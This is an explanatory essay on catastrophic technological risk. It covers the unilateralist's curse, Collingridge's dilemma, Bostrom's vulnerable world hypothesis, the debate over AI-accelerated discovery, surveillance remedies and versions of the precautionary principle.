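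Uncertainty can make the imbalance worse, because people who expect to gain have a reason to argue for the more hopeful estimate. The law review article cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries. When nobody knows how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure favours the higher figures, and the fleet overfishes even where laws are meant to prevent it. Something similar can happen in research. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) discusses scientists who altered flu viruses in ways that could make them more dangerous. When challenged, they tended to rely on internal reviews, on reviewers whose priorities were close to their own, and on general appeals to the value of knowledge. Armstrong does not accuse them of bad faith, and defending one's own field is normal in a competitive profession. But the usual reviews were designed for ordinary research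 problems and may work badly when there is a small chance of an enormous disaster.

When harm is local, courts can correct part of the imbalance by making companies pay. They cannot do this after a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the company or destroy the courts, so any correction has to come beforehand. One possibility is to give people who do not stand to gain from an experiment a real say in whether it goes ahead.

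### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful step could be likely even if nobody were selfish or afraid of a rival. Suppose several laboratories know how to make a dangerous virus, and each can publish the method. All of them want only what is best for humanity, but publishing would do more harm than good. Each laboratory judges independently, with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that publishing is worthwhile.

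The chance that one laboratory judges correctly is 0.95, so the chance that all *n* of them do is 0.95ⁿ. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is about 23 per cent for five laboratories and 64 per cent for twenty. Each laboratory is equally careful in both cases, but one mistake is enough, and twenty laboratories have more chances to make it. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who has most overestimated the item's value.

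One of their examples is the wild rabbit in Australia. Many people could have introduced rabbits, but in the mid-nineteenth century the country still had almost none. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, partly for hunting, and reportedly said they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

A group can change the odds by changing who decides. The figures below are for five actors who err independently, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a harmful act and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial one.

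| Rule | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial act does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor may proceed | 23% | 3 in 10 million |
| One chosen actor decides for all | 5% | 5% |
| The majority decides | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Everyone must agree | 3 in 10 million | 23% |

Requiring everyone to agree reverses the problem, because a single pessimist can then block something useful. This is one reason agreements to hold back are fragile. A treaty that takes effect only when every government ratifies it can fail because one of them misjudges its value.

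Sharing information can work even better than a vote. If the errors in the five estimates are independent and follow a bell curve, a decision based on the average estimate would approve the harmful act only about once in 8,500 cases. But the actors may not know who the others are, and well-informed people often still disagree. With a dangerous virus, sharing the details could be the act the laboratories are deciding whether to take.

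Actors who cannot communicate can still each demand stronger evidence before going ahead. If one laboratory alone has a 5 per cent chance of making a mistake, twenty laboratories would each have to cut their own chance to about 1 in 390 to keep the chance that any of them makes one at 5 per cent. They would then miss some beneficial opportunities, and they would need to know roughly how many others faced the same choice.

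Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people should act as the group decides, even if they privately disagree. People could follow an existing law or hold a vote. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, though it would leave everything to one person's judgement. National laws are not enough when the effects cross borders, because the country with the most favourable view of the act can still allow it. It is unclear who should vote. If three governments could cool the planet and two wanted to, a vote among the three would approve it even if nearly everyone else on Earth objected.

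All these figures assume that the laboratories' errors are independent. If every laboratory relies on the same calculation, they will all be right or all be wrong. The chance that at least one publishes then falls to 5 per cent, but a vote does not lower it further.

Armstrong accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often limit the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. He also doubts that a single city would start cooling the planet over the world's objections, although many cities could afford it. He thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection, as with new technologies, poorly regulated fields and rare but extreme disasters.

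Another objection is that many people we now admire acted against the wishes of nearly everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal deference might not have improved the past, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that older societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have partly corrected for it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses the concession about deference to argue against them.

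Most of the admired cases also involved ideas or disclosures that other people could respond to, and a bad idea rarely prevents anyone from proposing a better one. These cases are therefore a good reason to tolerate dissent, but a much weaker reason to accept the release of a virus or an altered organism that nobody can take back.

### Too early to know, too late to stop

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston in England, argued that people can change a technology's course fairly easily while it is new, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, he wrote, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

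The delay makes control harder because people come to depend on the technology. Drivers buy cars and move to suburbs, manufacturers hire workers, and all of them then have a reason to resist new rules. Someone who wants to stop a technology may therefore lack evidence at first and political support later, and the technology can spread without anyone deciding that it should.

Experience since 1980 suggests that this happens less often than Collingridge's argument implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way. For example, chemists may already understand the exhaust from an entirely new engine. Rich countries did eventually make manufacturers clean up their cars, though only after millions of dirty ones were on the road.

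Nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest case of his dilemma, has had a much better safety record than many people had feared, because operators ran reactors at a limited number of sites and engineers added several layers of protection. The article gives a figure of about 35 deaths soon after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, with some 4,000 more projected from cancer. It gives an estimate of 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power stations in 2010 alone.

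The article adds that catching up later counts as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime. Like trial and error, catching up later fails when the first serious mistake is global and permanent.

Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and choosing many small units over a few large ones. This advice is sensible when people can choose between a reversible and an irreversible way of doing something, but it offers little help when the only way to learn the effects is to take the irreversible step.

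### Will somebody do it anyway?

A scientist who has doubts about a project may continue because she thinks someone else would soon take her place. The general form of this belief is called the technology completion conjecture. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg quotes Bostrom's 2009 version, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

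Sandberg's evidence includes inventions that arrived long after somebody first imagined them. Leonardo da Vinci sketched a flying machine with a rotating screw, and helicopters came centuries later. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it. Attempts at prohibition have also often failed. Canada banned margarine for decades, largely to please the dairy industry. The United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, but people could easily copy the computer code.

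Several bans provide evidence against the belief that new technologies cannot be stopped. A 1995 international protocol banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them on a battlefield, and interest in them seems to have stayed low. Militarily useful weather modification has not appeared since a 1977 convention against it. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and the bans have largely held. However, the early weather techniques were unreliable and few people wanted to clone themselves, so these cases do not show that governments can stop a technology that works well and that many people want.

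Sandberg concludes that bans work best when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide and enforce. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. None of the bans he examined was completely effective, and he thinks this is a bad sign for a world where someone might develop a cheap and deadly technology.

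His examples are all inventions that eventually arrived, but a fair test of the conjecture would also count the ideas that nobody ever realised. The conjecture sets no deadline, so its defenders can always say that a missing technology will come later.

For someone deciding whether to proceed now, when a technology is built may matter more than whether it is eventually built. Sandberg notes that engineers could probably have built Babbage's machine with the precision available in his day, but it took about 170 years. In the Manhattan Project example, the physicists needed only ten years of delay to learn whether the atmosphere would burn, even if a bomb was certain to follow.

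Bostrom accepts that it can matter when a technology arrives, even if its arrival is inevitable. He considers a halt to all invention unrealistic, and so harmful that, if permanent, it would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he thinks people can sensibly refuse particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could let countries make bomb material in smaller plants that are harder to detect. A scientist who declines such work may delay it only slightly, but the length of the delay is a factual question outside the scope of the conjecture.

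### Uncertainty as a reason to carry on

Some people argue that ignorance of the consequences is itself a reason to proceed. The economist Tyler Cowen made this argument about AI in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He observed that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of what would follow. The press contributed to religious wars and spread the writings of Hitler and Lenin, but Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also warned that people who argue about the distant future for long enough will talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments by which a society copes.

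Cowen then considered the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replied that staying on the ground is not an option, because he expected Americans' long period of relative safety without radical technological change to end regardless of what they did about AI. He thought they might as well get the benefits of more intelligence, which could include help against other existential risks. He also feared that China would take the lead if America waited, and he saw no prospect of international cooperation. On a podcast two months later, he argued that the worriers needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give the state more power over an uncertain risk. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) announced the episode with the host's summary.

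The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The "safe uncertainty fallacy" is his name for inferring that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He asked readers to imagine an alien starship 100 miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would call it safe just because they didn't know what it was going to do.

Alexander considered three ways to make Cowen's argument work and objected to each. The first is that extinction is unlikely because no earlier invention has caused it. But someone could instead point out that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones, which would suggest a very high risk. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. But the outcomes need not be equally likely, and a person could make the risk look as small as they liked by adding harmless outcomes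 to the list. The third is that a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander recalled that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

These replies refute the claim that uncertainty makes extinction unlikely, but they do not show that the risk is high. Alexander put it at 33 per cent without arguing for that number in his reply. His suggestion that a completely uncertain statement deserves a probability of 50 per cent has the same weakness he found in counting scenarios. If the possible outcomes are extinction and survival, each gets a half, but if we divide survival into flourishing and decline, extinction gets a third.

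Alexander also left out Cowen's claim that the old stability is ending anyway. If Cowen is right, stopping AI would not make people safe again, and they have to compare the dangers of proceeding with those of holding back. But this comparison requires some judgement about what AI will do. Cowen made several such judgements himself, including that the good would considerably outweigh the bad and that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. Someone who is agnostic about a technology's harms should be equally agnostic about its benefits.

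Cowen's historical examples are also less reassuring than they look, because only a civilisation that had survived its inventions could look back on them. The end of stability does not settle how fast to develop AI. Cowen supported research on making AI safe and had funded some of it, so he presumably thought that people could learn something useful before the consequences arrived. If so, slower development might give them time to learn more. Whether that would be worth the lost benefits and the advantage to rivals depends on estimates that a radical agnostic cannot make.

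## Will continued invention eventually produce a catastrophic technology?

Cowen was reassured by how inventions such as the printing press had turned out. Bostrom agrees that invention has done far more good than harm so far. But he attributes the absence of a self-inflicted catastrophe to luck, because he sees little sign that people have chosen their technologies carefully. His vulnerable world hypothesis is about what will happen if they keep inventing in the same way.

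### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. A white ball is a beneficial technology, and a grey ball is one that does moderate harm or has both good and bad effects. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, either always or by default. People cannot put a ball back after drawing it, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

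Put informally, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. The exact version has a condition attached. If technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

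- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
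- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Today, 15 per cent of the population is about 1.2 billion people. By his comparison, that percentage is more than double the share killed by both world wars and the 1918 flu combined. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by about 15 per cent at most. Bostrom set the threshold well below extinction because he wanted to know what dangers could justify drastic political change. Even people who dislike surveillance might accept a lot of it to prevent a billion deaths.

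Civilisation could therefore survive even if the hypothesis were true, provided that it changed its institutions in time. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It is also very hard to refute, because he sets no date and a run of safe inventions doesn't rule out a catastrophic one later.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

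Bostrom sorts the possible black balls into four types, which he numbers 1, 2a, 2b and 0.

In a Type 1 vulnerability, a technology makes mass destruction too easy for individuals or small groups. Nick Bostrom's example is "easy nukes". When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to build. It turned out to need several kilograms of fissile material, which is hard to produce. If it had needed only glass, metal and a battery, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea. Hundreds of people might then each have destroyed a city.

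The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still cause a catastrophe. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort could start a pandemic that killed billions, only one group would have to succeed to cause a catastrophe.

He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which means more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He estimates that halving their number might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether it would take one such person, a thousand or a million to devastate civilisation with a new weapon. That range spans six tenfold steps, and a factor of two is only about 0.3 of a step. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of those steps, halving the number of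 dangerous people would prevent the devastation in about 5 per cent of cases.

In a Type 2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During much of the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate from submarines even after a surprise attack, so neither had much to gain by attacking first. Had submarines been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and fear of being second could have started a war that neither side wanted. This scenario has some basis in history. He quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that the Americans had for a time known exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

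In a Type 2b vulnerability, many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming". If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, emissions might have led to 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about 3. Drivers and factory owners might then have destroyed civilisation together, though none of them could have done so alone.

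In a Type 0 vulnerability, a technology has a hidden danger that accidentally devastates civilisation. Bostrom's example, "surprising strangelets", is a high-energy physics experiment that sets off the strangelet disaster the Brookhaven reviewers had dismissed.

### When nobody sees the danger

Type 0 is the only one of the four in which coordination would not have helped, because the people responsible would have agreed to go ahead. It therefore fits poorly with the hypothesis that devastation will follow unless the world leaves the semi-anarchic condition. A world government that could watch everyone and settle every dispute might still approve the fatal experiment. Bostrom claims that much stronger policing and governance would protect against most vulnerabilities, not all, and he concedes in a note that leaders with such powers might become more prone to foolish decisions. A stronger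 government could at least require the less cautious to wait while others studied the danger.

Nuclear winter shows how long a technology's dangers can go unrecognised. The United States had nuclear weapons in 1945, but scientists took almost 40 years to realise that smoke and dust from a nuclear war might drastically cool the planet (Dickens 2020, *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*). Cold War planners prepared for such a war without considering what might have been its worst consequence. Scientists still disagree about how bad it would be, and William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), judge a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely even after a full-scale war with today's weapons.

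Researchers sometimes see the danger in time. In a talk on superintelligence, Nielsen describes scientists who were working, mostly out of curiosity, towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Some came to fear that immune systems would not recognise these organisms, which could then spread unchecked. Many of the scientists publicly gave up the work. They had not been competing to build a weapon or trying to harm anyone, so they might well have continued without the warning.

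Not every suggested danger deserves such a response. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) argues that CERN's claim to have made the collider "safe enough" would meet much stronger resistance today, but that people should not let each new hypothesis paralyse them. Before acting on a hypothesis, people need some confidence that its probability is not vanishingly small, and they need to look for others with a similar or larger expected loss. The paper's own example is the possibility that a theory underlying quantum mechanics would greatly improve computing and machine learning.

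### The arithmetic of repeated draws

Bostrom does not say how likely a black ball is. For the sake of illustration, let each invention carry a 0.1 per cent risk of devastating civilisation, independently of all the others. The chance of surviving 1,000 inventions is then:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The chance of surviving 1,000 inventions that each carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe is about 37 per cent, the same as for 100 steps with a 1 in 100 risk each. When each risk is small, the chance of surviving them all is close to e⁻ᵀ, where T is the sum of the individual risks. T is 1 in both cases, and e⁻¹ is about 0.37. For 10,000 inventions with the same 1 in 1,000 risk, T is 10 and the chance of survival falls to about 1 in 22,000. If the risk per invention never falls below some fixed level, T grows without limit as inventions accumulate, and eventual disaster becomes almost certain.

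Few people would expect the risk to stay constant for so long, and the result changes greatly if it does not. Each case below starts at the same risk of 0.1 per cent.

| What happens to the risk | Chance of surviving 1,000 inventions |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | 37% |
| It halves every 200 inventions | 76% |
| It doubles every 200 inventions | About 1 in 8,000 |
| Each dangerous invention has one antidote, equally likely to come before or after it | 61% |
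| Each dangerous invention has four antidotes, any of which is enough, and all five come in random order | 82% |

If the risk keeps halving, the risks of all future inventions add up to about 0.29, however many there are, which leaves about a 75 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. Endless invention therefore does not guarantee disaster, as long as people become safer quickly enough.

The cases with antidotes assume that an antidote prevents the disaster if it comes before the dangerous invention and is useless if it comes later. If there are four antidotes and the order is random, the dangerous invention comes first one time in five, which reduces the effective risk from 0.1 to 0.02 per cent. Random order is probably too optimistic an assumption for some technologies, because researchers often have to study a danger before they can protect against it. Treating late antidotes as useless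 is too pessimistic for other technologies, which may take years to spread, so that an antidote could still arrive in time.

Bostrom accepts that the basic urn is too simple. He suggests that some balls could have a texture that hints at their colour, and that elastic bands could join others together, so that drawing one pulls out several more. He also replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors all grabbing at once. These changes matter because they let people influence what they draw, for example by trying to get protective inventions first.

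### What a clean record shows

If people made 1,000 comparable inventions, each with a 0.3 per cent risk of disaster, they would have only a 5 per cent chance of avoiding one. A record of 1,000 inventions without a disaster would therefore be fairly good evidence that the risk was lower. But it would do little to distinguish a risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 in a million. Over the next 1,000 inventions, the chance of disaster would be 63 per cent at the higher of those two risks and 0.1 per cent at the lower.

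The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this kind of problem. If someone initially considers every level of risk equally likely, and then observes n safe draws, the chance that the next m will also be safe is:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

By Laplace's rule, after 1,000 safe inventions, the chance of getting through 1,000 more is about 50 per cent. The chance would be about the same if we counted inventions more finely and had a million behind us and a million ahead. However, the rule assumes, before any evidence, that a 90 per cent risk per invention is as plausible as a tiny one. Someone who began by thinking that nearly all inventions were harmless would get a much more reassuring answer.

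A more serious difficulty is that past and future inventions may not be comparable. Most past inventions, such as ploughs and sewing machines, could not have killed a billion people even with the worst luck, so their record is little evidence about the risk from technologies that act on the whole planet or copy themselves.

Observer selection also weakens the record as evidence about extinction, since nobody would be alive to observe it. It matters less for devastation as Bostrom defines it, because a catastrophe that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave billions of witnesses. No new technology has yet caused a catastrophe on that scale, which is some evidence about the risk, though limited.

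Near misses can add to this evidence. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom cites an analysis of Cold War incidents that put the chance of avoiding nuclear war altogether at below 50 per cent. But the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the danger had been low all along. The same incidents can support either view, because a crisis that ended peacefully may show how close people came to disaster or how well their safeguards worked.

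The lack of any sign of alien civilisations does not show that technology leads to self-destruction, since it could also mean that technical civilisations hardly ever arise. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) opens with a passage in which the astronomer Carl Sagan considered the possibility that all such civilisations destroy themselves before they advance much further. Sagan thought this despair premature.

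### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen puts the Type 1 danger in more practical terms. He asks whether anyone will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today.

Whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on circumstances. A virus that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous to a country with an effective shield. But some recipes might be what he calls dominant, meaning extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances, whatever else people had invented. A cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be one. He finds that example implausible and worries more about something easily made that copies itself. Waiting for a defence against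 a dominant recipe would not work, and probably the only protection would be to suppress the branches of science that led to it.

Nielsen thinks people will probably discover recipes for ruin if science continues under its present institutions. He admits this is largely an intuition, and suggests that such intuitions come from training. Physicists and chemists have learned how much power can be hidden in ordinary matter, while many economists have little sense of this. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an expert on explosives who had taught physics and chemistry, said the atomic bomb would never go off. The idea that bringing two pieces of metal together could destroy a city would seem absurd to someone who knew nothing of nuclear physics.

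Leahy's mistake shows that a competent expert can overlook an extreme possibility, but not that many more such possibilities exist. People have also imagined plenty of weapons that turned out to be impossible. Better evidence may be hard to get, because anyone who could describe a recipe in detail would have good reason not to publish it. The public would then see no detailed recipes even if some existed.

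### Dangers that nobody has listed

Dickens argues that the worst risks may be ones that nobody has thought of yet. He starts with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which are 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims. In this list, the risks that people recognised more recently tend to be larger. Ord also remarked that scientists in 1930 would have missed most of the risks in his book, since nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission or built a computer. If the pattern continues, future technologies may bring even larger risks.

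A few people have tried to estimate this risk. Ord gave unforeseen risks from human activity a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. In an earlier report, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put unknown consequences at 1 in 1,000, but still ranked them above every known risk except possibly AI.

Dickens considers the objection that new risks look larger only because people understand them less. Someone who knew how violent an asteroid impact would be, but not how rarely large asteroids strike, might greatly overestimate the danger. Estimates for newer risks could also fall as people learn more. He does not find this convincing, because modern technology has no precedent and the superpowers came close to nuclear war more than once. But the objection does reveal a weakness in his argument, because he extrapolates from a trend in one philosopher's opinions, and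 there is no record of existential catastrophes to check it against. He says he is no more than 50 per cent confident in the argument.

More research could uncover unknown dangers that are already possible, as it did with nuclear winter, but it would probably reveal much less about dangers that depend on later inventions. For those, making society generally better at coping with shocks may be more useful. Dickens notes that this could still be a poor use of money, because people know more about how to reduce the known risks, which they already badly neglect.

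### What if AI speeds up discovery?

The number of inventions per year may rise. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, a century of technological progress will probably happen in a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the amount of mental work AI can do is growing hundreds of times faster. Once AI contributes as much as people do, total research effort will start to grow at roughly AI's rate.

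They estimate the effect with a standard kind of economic model:

g = α × S⁰·⁷⁵ ÷ A²·⁴

Here g is the rate of technological progress, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 allows for duplicated work, so a hundredfold increase in effort speeds up progress only about 30-fold. Dividing by A²·⁴ reflects that ideas tend to become harder to find, so each time the level of technology doubles, the same effort produces less than a fifth as much progress.

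In this model, research effort must grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. Their cautious forecast is a 10-million-fold increase, enough for more than 300 years of progress. This leaves a large margin for obstacles such as slow experiments and equipment shortages. They expect AI to design much better experiments and to replace some experiments with simulations.

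But the margin depends on the model. They acknowledge in a note that if extra researchers eventually have almost nothing useful to do except wait for results, the same increase in effort speeds up progress by only a little more than tenfold, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. In that case, the conclusion is no longer clear.

The speed of invention makes no difference in the simplest version of the urn. With a constant 0.1 per cent risk per invention, the chance of surviving 1,000 inventions is 37 per cent whether they take a century or a decade. But speed matters because people and institutions would not speed up along with invention. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times faster. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.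 His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed they would have chosen a much riskier course if forced to decide within 24 hours.

According to Nielsen, superintelligence might uncover recipes for ruin that people would otherwise never have found. He thinks this would be a problem even if every AI system obeyed its user, because some users would want to do harm. Developers could build their systems to refuse dangerous requests, but others could build systems without such limits. He thinks the best counterargument is that society has usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared, as when countries agreed to protect the ozone layer. He expects this to keep working in the short term, but finds the argument much harder to defend over a longer period.

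### Could faster progress be safer?

Critics of the hypothesis point out that invention also produces defences, and that there are often several against a dangerous technology. Vaccines, better protective equipment and cleaner indoor air could all reduce the harm from an engineered disease. If enough inventions protect against others, stopping halfway could be more dangerous than continuing, because the world might have the weapons without the defences.

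The critics can also argue for faster research. Suppose a dangerous technology carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster per year until someone develops a defence, which takes 30 years. The chance of avoiding disaster for that long is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent. If all research went ten times faster, the defence would take 3 years and the chance would be about 94 per cent.

This argument works best when research is the slow part. Acceleration helps less if a vaccine exists but factories still have to make billions of doses, or if governments have to negotiate a treaty. More dangers would also appear at the same time, and the same officials would have to deal with all of them. If they responded worse under pressure, faster progress could make people less safe. It would not help at all against a dominant recipe, which people would discover sooner.

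Stopping invention permanently would also be dangerous. Ord's estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and natural pandemics add up to about a 1 in 5,000 chance of existential catastrophe per century. At that rate, humanity would have about an 82 per cent chance of surviving the next 1,000 centuries, but a catastrophe would eventually happen unless humanity developed better defences. Existing weapons would add to the risk. These are strong reasons not to stop forever, but much weaker reasons not to delay by ten or twenty years, because very little of the natural risk falls within so short a period.

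In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) also doubts that the world is becoming steadily more vulnerable. He accepts that disasters like "easy nukes" are conceivable, but warns against relying too heavily on governance.

### Surveillance as a remedy and a danger

If a few ordinary people could each destroy a city, punishing them afterwards would not be enough. Bostrom therefore describes what a government might have to do to stop them all in advance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP in total.

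He argues only that the vulnerable world hypothesis is one reason for stronger policing and global governance, one that people should weigh against the reasons on the other side. He does not conclude that anyone should build the surveillance system. But he doubts that governments could safely wait for a clear threat, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days before an attack. A government could instead build it early and leave most of it switched off. He acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch it on.

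Critics reply that such a government could itself be catastrophic. States have carried out many of the worst mass killings in history, often against their own people. Under a world government, the victims would have no foreign country to flee to and no rival power to help them. A regime afraid of losing power would also have reason to develop the most dangerous weapons and to suppress useful inventions that might strengthen its opponents. Bostrom recognises part of this danger, and warns that political progress might end permanently if a harmful ideology captured a world government.

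He suggests that several independent bodies should have to approve any use of the system, and that it should reveal only the information each official needs. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. This is possible, but only if the safeguards last as long as the system does. He wants the system to stop only acts that nearly everyone condemns, but cameras that can detect someone making a bomb can also be used to find dissidents.

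A government may also have the power to prevent a disaster but not want to use it. Many governments could tax fossil fuels heavily but subsidise them instead, because the people who benefit are better organised than those who pay. A world government could have the same problem on a larger scale.

Even a well-meaning government would make many mistakes. If 8,000 of the world's eight billion people were planning mass destruction, a system that identified all of them but wrongly accused 0.1 per cent of everyone else would accuse about 1,000 innocent people for every guilty one.

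Narrower measures avoid most of these problems when a technology depends on equipment or materials that few people have. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain laboratories, closer tracking of sensitive materials, and having a few monitored companies make DNA to order so that buyers do not need their own machines. He expects such measures to cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time. They would do little against a weapon that anyone could make from common materials, the case that led him to consider watching everyone.

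## When does precaution justify refusing or delaying a technology?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, use "response risk" to mean the danger that a remedy for catastrophic risk will do net harm. For example, if a government watched everyone to catch a few bomb-makers, the surveillance could itself end in catastrophe. Refusing a technology carries the same danger, because it may deprive people of a cure, a source of energy or a defence.

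The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a serious possible harm can justify restraint before anyone has proved the harm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, much of the principle's appeal comes from cases such as asbestos, where regulators disregarded a danger because nobody had proved the link with lung disease. By the time proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. But the rules differ so much that someone could reasonably accept one and reject another.

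### The Rio and Wingspread versions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. It bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage".

Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that people who take no precautions still conform to the Rio version of the precautionary principle, provided they do not give scientific uncertainty as their reason. They could say instead that the measures cost too much.

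The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers weak versions of this kind trivial, because everyone already accepts that precautions do not require absolute proof. But opponents of regulation have often argued that the harm was still unproven, which suggests that not everyone accepts this. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks the weak version does restrict how regulators may reach decisions. A standard cost-benefit analysis needs a probability for each outcome, so a regulator who insists on one when nobody can supply the probabilities may wait indefinitely. Steel takes the principle to exclude methods that delay decisions in this way.

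A stronger version came out of a January 1998 meeting at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting, and SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the text, which 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on. This version applies to any threat of harm to human health or the environment, whether or not the harm is serious. It calls for precautionary measures even if the causes are not fully established, and for an open, democratic decision that considers every alternative, including doing nothing.

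The Wingspread version also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, but this does not settle how much proof is enough. Critics have taken it to mean that inventors must prove their products absolutely safe, which nobody can do. Supporters usually mean that inventors must show safety to some agreed standard, as drug companies already do. Shifting the burden can also change how much people learn about a product's risks. If a company may sell a product until somebody proves it harmful, it has a reason not to look for harm. Requiring evidence of safety before sale gives it a reason to run tests.

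### Harm, evidence and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle specifies a kind of harm, a level of evidence that an activity might cause that harm, and a remedy. Changing any of the three produces a different rule.

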